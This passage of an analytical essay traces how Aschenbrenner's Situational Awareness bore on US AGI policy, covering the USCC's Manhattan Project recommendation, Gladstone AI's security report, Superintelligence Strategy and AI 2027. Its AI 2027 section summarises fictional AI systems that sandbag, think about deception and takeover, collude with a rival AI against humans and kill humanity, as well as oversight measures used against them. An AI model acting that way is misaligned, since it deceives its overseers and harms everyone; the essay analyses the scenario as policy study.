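Holmes, in *This AI milestone is getting big bets from top investors*, says that *Situational Awareness* went viral in Silicon Valley, in Washington and on Wall Street. Transformer calls it "widely read". *Panda vs. Eagle* is a better source than either, because its author worked in AI policy and wrote it less than four months after the essay was published. It says the essay had taken "the AI policy bubble by storm". This is good evidence that specialists were reading and discussing the essay, but not that they agreed with it, and the *Panda vs. Eagle* author plainly did not.

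Repetition makes such a claim look stronger than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a journalist is twice as likely to call the essay influential if officials acted on it as if they did not. Three journalists with separate sources would then multiply the odds of real influence by eight (2 × 2 × 2). If all three relied on the same source, together they would only double the odds. Neither Holmes nor Fortune gives a source for the claim, so a cautious reader should count them as little more than one independent source.

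There is one eyewitness account of Aschenbrenner changing somebody's mind. In their June 2024 interview, Patel described dinners at which Aschenbrenner had talked to "somebody who has a major voice in how things go". Patel said that by the end of the meal the person was seriously considering a worldview that would have seemed alien at the start. Patel, who is a friend of Aschenbrenner's, declined to identify the guest, who may not have been an official. The account is also better evidence of Aschenbrenner's persuasiveness in person than of the essay's influence.

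The evidence about investors is much better. Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor, told Fortune that he found the paper "provocative", and he put his own money into Aschenbrenner's fund. He also said that in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model and technology shares fell, a major technology fund held on to its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." There is still no similar account from a named security reader of what they read and what they did next.

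Congress seems to have taken up the subject late. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported on a June 2025 hearing of the Select Committee, a year after the essay, and said lawmakers showed "a level of situational awareness that would have been unthinkable just months ago". The phrase was the journalist's own and doesn't show that anyone there had read Aschenbrenner. Pilots and soldiers have used it for decades, and AI researchers already used it for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

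The lawmakers' statements were also more cautious than a call to race. One witness, Beall (2025), told them that the United States was in two races with China. The first was a familiar competition for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage, and the second was an unprecedented race towards superintelligence. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi responded to the discussion by promising a bill requiring AGI to be aligned with human values. He wanted no AI released until people knew it was safe, "whether it's American AI or Chinese AI".

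### What Biden's officials already believed

Some of the US government had noticed AGI about two years before *Situational Awareness*, though Aschenbrenner wrote as if none of it had. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, ran a planning exercise for several agencies on how an AI arms race with China might go. According to an article excerpted in Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, the scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and included the arrival of AGI.

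Transformer reports that important Biden officials shared the worries about imminent AGI that spread through Washington after ChatGPT appeared. It suggests several sources for these ideas, including CSET, the research organisation RAND, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his think tank. The charity Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. (It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) Officials were therefore hearing parts of Aschenbrenner's case from advisers and colleagues before he published it.

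The Senate had also begun to ask about AGI. In May 2024, three weeks before the essay appeared, a bipartisan group of four senators encouraged committees to define the term, estimate how likely AGI was and how great its risks would be, and then write a policy based on that assessment. The senators did not assume that AGI was close. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes their recommendation as a sign that American policymakers were starting to discuss the subject.

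In January 2025, during his last days in office, Sullivan telephoned Axios with a warning, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) published. He said the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America came out ahead. He was also troubled that private companies, not the government, controlled the technology. Aschenbrenner had put the same fears together seven months earlier, but the 2022 exercise makes it much less likely that Sullivan borrowed them from him. Sullivan has since said that as national security adviser he took very seriously the possibility of transformative AI within a couple of years, though he did not consider it inevitable.

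Sullivan also differs from Aschenbrenner on policy toward China. In an interview after he left office, which 80,000 Hours republished in *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*, Sullivan argued for "managed competition", in which the two countries "compete like hell" but keep enough guardrails to prevent conflict. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects little from agreements with Beijing until America is far ahead.

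Situational Awareness may have helped officials who already held its views explain them to colleagues who did not. An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it in a form that outsiders could follow. A single document with graphs, dates and a clear enemy is easier to pass around an office than private conversations. Such influence would leave little trace, because people seldom record which document convinced a colleague. That would explain why the essay could be widely read in Washington while no official credits it with a change of policy.

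### The hedge fund

Aschenbrenner announced his investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, at the same time as the essay. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, invested early, as did the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Within two months, Kannegieter pointed out that Aschenbrenner had a conflict of interest because he was raising millions of dollars on the same forecast he wanted governments to act on. Kannegieter told policymakers to examine the forecast more closely for that reason.

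Former OpenAI researchers made harsher complaints to Fortune. One said many people agreed with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disapproved of his "stoking the U.S.-China race or raising money based off AGI hype". Another thought he either had stopped worrying about the danger to humanity or was being disingenuous. A former strategist in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the concern about AI risk, pointed out that a fund of that size provides real capital for AI development.

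Aschenbrenner declined to comment for the profile, but he had told Patel why he was starting the firm when the essay came out. He expected to make a lot of money, and he thought capital would matter even more after AGI. He also wanted independence. He said that most people who understood what was coming worked in AI laboratories and could not speak freely, but his firm would be "a brain trust on AI" that could speak publicly and advise important people. Sholto Douglas, a friend of his at Anthropic, told Fortune that the fund was a way to earn credibility in finance by backing the forecast with money. A spokesperson said that Aschenbrenner had invested almost all his net worth in the fund.

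That is fair evidence that he believes the forecast. He had also previewed the essay's themes in a talk at an OpenAI staff meeting, so he did not invent them to attract investors. But even if he is sincere, he has a conflict of interest over policy. The fund bought shares in chip, data-centre and power companies, which gain when America builds faster. They would probably fall if the government ordered the six-month delay that he says safety might require. The fund would not obviously profit from locking down laboratories. A sceptical official should therefore discount his advice on building more heavily than his advice on security.

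The Project creates a sharper problem because Aschenbrenner was urging the government to take charge of AGI, and hoping to advise important people, while his fund would have to judge when the government might take over the laboratories. He told Patel that an AGI investor must "get it right on nationalization". Neither Kannegieter nor Fortune's sources offer evidence that he slanted his advice to suit his investments, but anyone taking that advice would want to know what the fund owned. Public filings show only part of this, since they cover American shares but leave out short positions and foreign holdings.

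The fund has since grown much larger and nearly failed. It managed about $1.5 billion in autumn 2025. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, puts it at $45 billion before a crisis in July 2026, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* says more than $20 billion. Roytburg reports that about $10 billion remained after a 67% loss that month, which implies roughly $30 billion at the start of July if nobody added or withdrew money. Aschenbrenner had borrowed three or four dollars for every dollar of capital. When memory-chip shares fell, his lenders demanded more collateral, and he had to sell most of his public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount.

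Officials can learn very little from the losses about when AGI will arrive. A heavily indebted investor can be right about a technology and still be ruined by a bad month, and even after July the fund was up 80% for the year. He also still has a financial interest in Washington's decisions. In November 2026 Hedgeweek reported that he was discussing a relaunch with borrowed money, and that the fund held an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, one of the companies that The Project would absorb.

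## Two Washington reports on a government AGI project, 2024 and 2025

In *The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. Five months after he published, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to start an AGI programme. Congress had created the USCC in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects American security. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, released on 19 November, made 32 recommendations and listed the AGI programme first among the ten that members thought most important. All twelve members voted for the report, but a single vote on the whole report shows little about how strongly each of them supported the AGI recommendation.

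### What the commission asked for

The commission wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It recommended that Congress give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted Congress to have the defence secretary give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for government orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated government orders and all private orders.

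The recommendation included no budget or deadline and put no agency in charge. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had both relied on contracts with industry. His version would change much less than the merger of companies that Aschenbrenner predicted, because companies under contract could go on racing each other.

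The USCC also wanted to hold China back. In its fourth key recommendation, it asked for more experts and enforcement agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security, and for a task force to find new ways to limit China's access to advanced technology.

### The evidence about China

The report's third chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), sets out the commission's evidence, most of which puts the United States ahead. Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. China made only about 1% of its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67% of the world's cloud-computing market, against 8% for the three biggest Chinese providers. In February 2024, industry insiders estimated that Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and two months later Alibaba's chairman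 said it was two years behind.

The chapter also lists signs that China was catching up. By June 2024 some analysts thought two Chinese models roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 by some measures. State-led investment in the Chinese chip industry since 2014 may have reached $197.5 billion. The share of the world's top 2% of AI researchers working in China rose from under 3% in 2019 to 12% in 2022, while the American share fell from 65% to 57%.

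China was a serious competitor, but a country that wanted a strong AI industry and a modern army would do all of this whether or not it was trying to build AGI. Some of the USCC's own evidence suggests that China's government had other priorities. Chinese regulators made developers test each chatbot on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and submit a list of 5,000 to 10,000 that it would refuse to answer, about half of them political. A government that thought it was in a desperate race for AGI might not have slowed its companies down like this.

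Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. He went well beyond the chapter when he told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters, on the day the report came out, that "China is racing towards AGI." The journalist Garrison Lovely then searched the report for evidence of this and found that it mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation to race for it. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, later told a House committee that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

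Kuiken's argument did not depend on China racing. He told his fellow commissioners to assume that "we are going to be surprised at how advanced China is" and not to count on a warning from the intelligence agencies. DeepSeek's model, released two months after the report, gave him some support because it surprised many Americans. It was evidence of a Chinese company's ability, but it did not show what the Chinese government wanted.

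Lovely was reminded of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Better intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. The comparison is a good objection to Helberg, who made a factual claim without evidence, but a weaker one to Kuiken, who was asking for insurance. However, if the United States declared a race as insurance, it would give Beijing a reason to start one.

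### Errors in the report

Lovely found several basic mistakes about AI in the USCC chapter. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a model called GPT-3.5. It calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and says generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. The chapter also counts 33, 28 and 22 overseas data-centre clusters for three Chinese companies but gives the total as 81 instead of 83.

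Correcting these slips would not change the commission's argument, but they suggest that nobody who knew much about AI read the chapter closely before it was published. The recommendation itself contains a similar mistake. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first phrase describes AGI and the second describes superintelligence, and Lovely asked which the commission meant.

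The difference matters a great deal because Congress is supposed to fund the programme until it succeeds. An AI as good as a competent engineer would be valuable and might be manageable, but nobody yet knows how to control one that outdoes every human at everything. A programme aiming for the first could stop there and check whether its systems were safe, while one aiming for the second would have to keep going.

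### Did the idea come from Situational Awareness?

The USCC finished updating its text on 11 October 2024, four months after Situational Awareness came out, so Kuiken and Helberg had plenty of time to read the essay.

Little else connects them. Kuiken told Axios that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues, and he explained it without mentioning Aschenbrenner. The notes to the commission's pages on chips, computing power, models and data cite newspapers, think tanks and Chinese government documents, but not the essay. They do cite Sullivan's 2022 speech, in the chapter's opening pages on American policy.

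The commission had also begun its research before the essay was published. The chapter draws on a hearing on emerging technologies that Helberg co-chaired on 1 February 2024, where Luong (2024), an analyst at CSET, testified about Chinese investment in AI. But the staff's research seems to have had little to do with the AGI programme, because the programme appears in the recommendations but not in the analysis. That fits Kuiken's account of a commissioner proposing his own idea.

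Kuiken could have found the idea in several places. Altman had used the Manhattan Project comparison with intelligence officials in 2017, and people in Silicon Valley had talked about an American project for years. Kuiken had also been a national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, one of the four senators who in May 2024 urged congressional committees to work out a policy on AGI.

The content of the recommendation is the best test of whether the idea came from Aschenbrenner. A reader he had persuaded would probably have asked for locked-down laboratories, a lead long enough to leave some time for safety work, or a pact with allies. These were most of his reasons for a government project, and the commission asked for none of them. Like him, it compared the project to the Manhattan Project and aimed to reach AGI first, but both the comparison and the aim were common before he wrote. Situational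 Awareness may well have made the idea sound more respectable by the autumn of 2024, but there is no good evidence that Kuiken got it from Aschenbrenner.

### Gladstone AI's investigation

The second report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, does cite Aschenbrenner's essay, along with the commission. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run a small firm, Gladstone AI, published it in April 2025 after spending twelve months studying how a government superintelligence project might succeed or fail. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, former government hackers, constitutional lawyers, data centre builders, and researchers and executives at the leading AI companies. They also toured data centres with former special forces soldiers to see how the sites might be attacked, and met staff from dozens of congressional offices.

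The Harrises were worried about theft well before Aschenbrenner published. In an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, insiders told them that foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher said people at his company joked that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. Aschenbrenner's success may still have encouraged the Harrises to study a national project.

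Security professionals described to them how China might win from behind:

1. An American company gets noticeably close to superintelligence.
2. China sees this and steals what it needs to build the same system.
3. China sabotages the American company's work, in a way that looks like an accident or that it can deny.
4. Chinese companies finish the job with the stolen technology.

If this is right, speeding up an American company mainly leads to an earlier theft. "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," the Harrises wrote. They thought Beijing might at times know more than Washington about OpenAI's newest work, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies.

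*America's Superintelligence Project* identifies people and equipment as two routes into the laboratories besides hacking. Many researchers at leading American companies are Chinese nationals, and the Chinese Communist Party is known to pressure people with family or money in China, including American citizens. American data centres depend on Chinese-made components that could hide a means of spying or sabotage, and replacing the suppliers would take years. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China could attack.

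A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises he thought the companies put up with bad security because they expected the government to punish them only lightly for it, whereas slowing down to improve it could lose them the race to AGI. He admitted that he was guessing. If he was right, the contracts Kuiken proposed could make security worse, since they would pay the companies to go faster without making them safer from spies.

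The evidence is hard to check because most of the interviewees are anonymous and the Harrises blacked out some passages. The public cases they list are real and worrying. Chinese hackers sent OpenAI employees emails designed to break into their accounts, a former Google engineer took AI secrets to Chinese firms, and state-backed hackers stole a key that opened encrypted data at Microsoft. These cases prove that China is trying hard and sometimes succeeds, but not that it is inside every leading laboratory, as the Harrises think almost certain.

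Most of their advice needs only a weaker claim. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined government from stealing model weights unless their own government helps. That is a good argument for federal help with security, which Washington could provide without taking over AGI development or racing to build it.

### Endorsement or conditions?

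The Harrises do not recommend that the government launch a project. They write that the security problems need solving "whether or not we launch a national project" and that it is "still not obvious" how the government should work with the companies. The government could nationalise them, hire them as contractors or do something else. Many of the Harrises' recommendations would be useful in any of these cases.

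They said a project would need a new data centre designed from the start to resist attack, better suppliers, careful staff screening, a serious effort to test whether the AI could be controlled, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. They also wanted a plan for passing the economic benefits on to ordinary Americans. Because much of this would take years and they thought superintelligence might arrive soon, they wanted the work to start immediately.

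*America's Superintelligence Project* is much less neutral about the aim itself. It insists that superintelligence "must be built by, secured in, and controlled from America" and that the race has already begun. The report is best read as a conditional case for a national project by two people who expect the government to launch one eventually. An official who accepts their premises but cannot meet their conditions is in an awkward position, because they consider both a Chinese victory and an uncontrollable American system far worse than the downsides of acting.

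### Which warnings survived

The commission's recommendations reflected hardly any of Aschenbrenner's warnings about theft, loss of control, a race too close to allow for caution, and the power of whoever ran The Project. The closest the USCC chapter comes to a rule on guarding AI secrets is a proposal to keep Chinese investors off the boards of American technology start-ups. A short passage on AI safety covers the talks between Washington and Beijing, which it describes as limited on the Chinese side. It does not discuss whether an American AGI might escape control.

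Axios asked Kuiken whether humans might lose control of AGI. He accepted that there would be risks along the way and that people would have to confront them, but his answer was mainly about who should own the system. He said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." When asked about regulation, his colleague Randall Schriver said he would worry more if America were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

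The Harrises kept the warning about theft and made it the centre of their report. They also kept the warning about control, saying more than once that superintelligence may be impossible to control. They want evidence about this to influence which capabilities a project builds and when. They took the concentration of power more seriously than Aschenbrenner, who mostly trusted American institutions to handle it.

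Aschenbrenner's idea of a healthy lead changed the most. He wanted enough of a margin to pause, while the Harrises wanted to weigh caution against "an imperative for speed". They wanted the project to disrupt similar projects in rival countries, and to use any AI capabilities that could "buy America time" in offensive operations as soon as it developed them. Aschenbrenner had mentioned cyber-sabotage in his interview with Patel, but the Harrises made it part of the project's design. If it worked, it would lengthen the American lead by slowing China down, but it would also give China good reason to sabotage the American project.

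### The reply: a crash project invites sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) had made that objection a month earlier in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They were hard to dismiss as soft on China. Schmidt had chaired the national security commission that reported in 2021. Wang ran Scale AI, which sold data and software to the Pentagon, and Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

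They explicitly rejected the commission's proposal. They argued that a country seeking sole possession of superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, it may be able to disarm them. If it loses control of the system, its rivals may die along with it. A rival that understood this would not wait for the result.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also describe a series of escalating steps the rival could take. It could start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or damaging chips, then to open cyberattacks on power stations and cooling systems, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. A huge government compound would be visible to satellites and easy to hit. It would also be hard to staff in secret, because many of the best AI researchers are Chinese nationals. The project could exclude them and lose their talent,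 or include them and risk leaks.

"Superintelligence Strategy" described a standoff in which each country holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to wreck the attempt. It called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make the standoff stable, it recommended that governments state in advance what they would attack and place data centres far from cities. The paper did not call for America to stop competing. It recommended making more chips at home, keeping AI out of the hands of terrorists, and buying drones and other AI-enabled weapons.

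The Harrises and Hendrycks's group both expect China to attempt sabotage, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. The Harrises want to harden the American project until sabotage fails. If, as Hendrycks's group argues, deterrence depends on each side being able to stop the other, then a project that nobody can sabotage is the most alarming kind, and a rival would want to attack before the defences were finished. Hardening may still be the better choice if China would attempt theft or sabotage no matter what America did, but it is a much worse choice if China would otherwise leave American companies alone.

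The weakest part of the reply is the assumption that China would know when to act. A missile launch is obvious, but AI improves gradually, and a company's work on a new chatbot may look from outside like the last step to superintelligence. Satellites would also miss better algorithms. Beijing might well hesitate until it was too late, or strike at something harmless. An attack would also probably only delay the project, and it would risk a war between nuclear powers.

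It is also unclear why a government project should provoke more sabotage than private companies with equally large data centres and nearly the same ambitions. The best answer is that a government would announce its intention. Chinese leaders can assume that a company wants customers, but they would find that harder to believe about a programme that Congress had set up for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, with the defence secretary clearing the way. By that reasoning, much of the danger in the commission's proposal comes from its wording, and a quieter programme to secure the laboratories would be safer. An American promise to share the benefits might also help if Chinese leaders believed it.

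### What became of the proposal

In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating their report to lawmakers and officials. Axios expected work on specific bills to pick up once Congress finished the budget. Schriver hoped DeepSeek's success would help the new administration tighten export controls.

Little came of either hope. Dubach found that by 21 May 2026 the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for an AGI project. The commission's second step had therefore not happened either, because DX ratings get their legal force from that act. Congress had not provided the trillions, and the chip controls had loosened.

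The US government did adopt parts of the idea. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These resemble Kuiken's "contract vehicles", but they were for using AI in defence work, and the combined maximum of $800 million would not have built one of the largest data centres. In November 2025, a year after the commission's report, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, comparing it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The mission was to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research, with the aim of speeding up science rather than building AGI.

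The companies were raising hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres on their own, so a member of Congress who only wanted America to build quickly had little reason to spend public money on a government project. Officials who doubted that AGI was near had even less reason. The objection about sabotage may have persuaded someone, but nobody in government is on record as dropping the project because of it.

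The project's promoters also turned to other work. Helberg became an under secretary of state and spent his first months there on an agreement with allies about supplies of chips and minerals. In March 2026 the USCC's staff published *Two Loops*, a paper about a different Chinese advantage. It describes how freely available Chinese models spread through factories, logistics networks and robots, which produce real-world data in return.

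## AI 2027: what the race ending says and why it can be read both ways

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in the same month as the Harrises' report, and its story begins with the danger they described. An American company leads the world in AI, and Chinese spies have been inside it for years. Humanity dies out in one of the story's two endings and survives in the other, though the United States is ahead of China for most of both.

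### How China gets within two months

In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. China's leader has always preferred factories to software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party convince him that he can no longer ignore AGI. He starts to nationalise AI research. Companies begin sharing ideas, and over the next year the best researchers join a single group led by DeepCent. China also builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends more than 80% of its new AI chips there. China has to concentrate its effort because export controls have left it with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, much of it from smuggled or outdated chips.

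In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, but perhaps only once, because the company will tighten security afterwards. It waits for Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, and steals it in February 2027. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves get into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4% of the model from each, slowly enough to avoid a spike in network traffic. They finish in under two hours. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan.

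The theft keeps China in the race, but still behind. By August 2027 China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, almost all of it working for DeepCent. OpenBrain alone has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. OpenBrain's AI systems make its algorithmic research 25 times faster, compared with 10 times for DeepCent. DeepCent is only two months behind, but the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

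American officials draw up several options that August, including handing other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain and attacking China's. Diplomats also consider what an arms control treaty might look like, but the government prefers to widen its lead. China, which expects to lose, approaches American diplomats about a treaty without success.

In September OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been underperforming on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover in copies with no reason to think about either. This evidence is circumstantial, because the tools often raise false alarms. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the White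 House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that nobody has proved it misaligned and that slowing down would give up the American lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute.

### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the model's rules and retrains it a little, the warning signs go away, and the company's leaders wrongly persuade themselves that they have dealt with the risk. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain has perhaps ten alignment researchers to check the work of 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at 60 times human speed.

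In November 2027, when DeepCent is three months behind, China makes its best offer, "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause. The General Secretary fears that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence of misalignment. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods.

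From then on the race helps Agent-5 gain power. Agent-5 warns American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons with AI, while Chinese AI systems give Beijing the same warning about the United States. Both governments hand over more of their armed forces to AI and open special economic zones where AI systems run the factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

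In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms build-up. At the suggestion of their AI systems, they replace those systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about both countries. The deal is a sham because DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, and the two systems had already agreed to help each other against humans. Consensus-1 pursues their goals instead. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones to kill the survivors.

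OpenBrain never loses its lead in this ending. The lead is worthless to Washington because nobody there controls the AI that produced it.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fears. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it cannot plot without somebody noticing. It is also less useful than Agent-4, speeding up research 20 times rather than 70.

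All this uses up the American lead. OpenBrain slows down in October, and DeepCent catches up by December. This is about what a reader would expect from Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead, since the United States was only two months ahead.

OpenBrain recovers because America has computing power in reserve. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's 10%. The other companies' leaders accept this in return for places in the merged project, much as Aschenbrenner expected.

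China understands what the merger means, so in December 2027 it seeks a mutual slowdown and considers war if it cannot get one. The diplomats discuss stopping AI development, merging the two projects, and setting up an international inspectorate. Neither government wants to be seen giving in or believes that inspections would stop the other from cheating. The talks fail, and America tightens its export controls.

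By January 2028, OpenBrain has an aligned model, Safer-2. In February, Safer-3 speeds up research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model, and American cyberattacks are slowing China by 40%. Safer-3 sets out three strategies for the president. America could hold back and let China overtake it, race hard enough to crush China, or accept a compromise that lowers the risk of war and leaves more time for caution. The president chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose."

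The slowdown therefore lasts only a few months before an all-out race resumes. When OpenBrain builds its first superintelligence, Safer-4, in April, its researchers disagree about whether it is aligned, and some beg for more time. The company presses on because DeepCent is close behind, and this time the AI turns out to be aligned.

DeepCent had no time to fix its model and ends up with a misaligned superintelligence. In July 2028 that system secretly offers to betray China in exchange for resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and tells the White House, while Beijing hears only about a generous peace treaty. Around 2030 large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup ends Communist Party rule, and elections follow. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations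 but is obviously under American control.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| China's bid for a mutual slowdown | America refuses it | Talks fail |
| American lead | Never lost | Lost by December 2027, regained by February 2028 |
| American AI | Misaligned | Aligned from January 2028 |
| Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
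| Deal between the AI systems | Betrays both countries | Betrays China |
| Result | Human extinction in 2030 | American-led world government |

### The case for a warning

The race ending contradicts the argument for racing. America gets to superintelligence first and everyone dies. A Chinese lead would have made no difference, since DeepCent's AI is misaligned too. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project concludes that an international race "will lead to cutting corners on safety". It also points out that OpenBrain's AI uses the race with China as an excuse to win wider deployment. Before it kills everyone, this AI makes arguments for speed that a national security official will find familiar.

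China's behaviour also supports this reading. It asks for arms control in August and for a slowdown in both endings. In the race ending, the American president turns down an offer that most Americans want him to discuss. AI 2027 therefore doesn't support the claim that Beijing would never negotiate, although China asks mainly because it is losing and might be less interested if it were ahead.

The AI Futures Project found the race ending the most plausible when it wrote the story, and added the slowdown ending afterwards to show how things might go better. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from MIRI, where Thomas Larsen once worked on AI safety, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". On that view, officials shouldn't take much comfort from the slowdown ending, in which America wins.

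### The case for racing

A reader who starts with China's theft of Agent-2 can instead conclude that the United States should guard its laboratories and get further ahead, which is close to what Aschenbrenner recommends. The theft narrows the American lead, and OpenBrain's leaders give the narrow lead as their main reason for not pausing. Without the theft, the committee might have had many months to investigate Agent-4.

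Diplomacy does badly throughout. The only deals between the two countries that go ahead are tricks that their AI systems design.

The slowdown ending best supports a race argument, because American dominance makes caution possible. OpenBrain can give up its lead and win it back only because it ends up with five times DeepCent's computing power. If China had held 30% of the world total, the same slowdown might have let DeepCent pull ahead with a misaligned model. An official could reasonably conclude that America needs as many chips as possible, and China as few, before anyone risks a pause. The president's decision to crush China also turns out well for nearly everyone except the Chinese government.

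The LessWrong post *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* discusses another pattern that the critic SE Gyges noticed. Chinese AI is always misaligned in the story and only American AI is ever aligned, so safety and an American victory "happen to be the exact same concerns". Gyges is right about the pattern, though the story attributes it to DeepCent being behind, having fewer alignment experts, and being under orders to pick a quick fix. An American company in that position might well make the same mistake. But no such company appears, and a reader who remembers only the outcomes will remember that the one trustworthy superintelligence was American.

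Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, explained the pressure to race in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post giving his own opinions on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He compared superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly, which its holder has a strong incentive to use at once. Like Hendrycks and his co-authors, he thought a rival about to come second might do something drastic beforehand. He also expected governments to fear AI hacking before they feared AI-enabled biological weapons. That would weaken the case for a pause, because no government would want its rival's automated hackers to get ahead. He thought the danger of a desperate Chinese attack might create an opening for a deal, but left readers to judge how likely that was.

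### The ending that is missing

In both endings, international cooperation comes up only as an idea that fails, and the American and Chinese governments never slow down together under an agreement that people negotiated and could check. The reader's choice is between the United States racing with Agent-4 and the United States pausing alone, then racing with a safer AI.

Appendix S, on verification, makes cooperation look more practical than the plot does. In its most promising scheme, each country registers its advanced chips with the other and fits them with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are doing. Each side would help design the devices and send inspectors. Both would probably hide some data centres. But the AI Futures Project argues that this would matter little as long as AI research depends on computing power, because a hidden site with 5% of the original computing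 power could do research only about 5% as fast.

This is a partial answer to Aschenbrenner, who thinks a country could break a treaty in secret and win within months. A country cheating with so little computing power would struggle to overtake large monitored data centres where AI development was still progressing. The answer is weaker if both countries have switched their chips off altogether. Appendix S concedes that in the long run such a ban would favour whichever side was better at smuggling and spying.

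The December talks fail for political reasons. Engineers think they could probably check compliance, but the politicians do not trust the checks or each other. Someone who reads only the story could easily conclude that verification is impossible.

### What the reader believes about Agent-4

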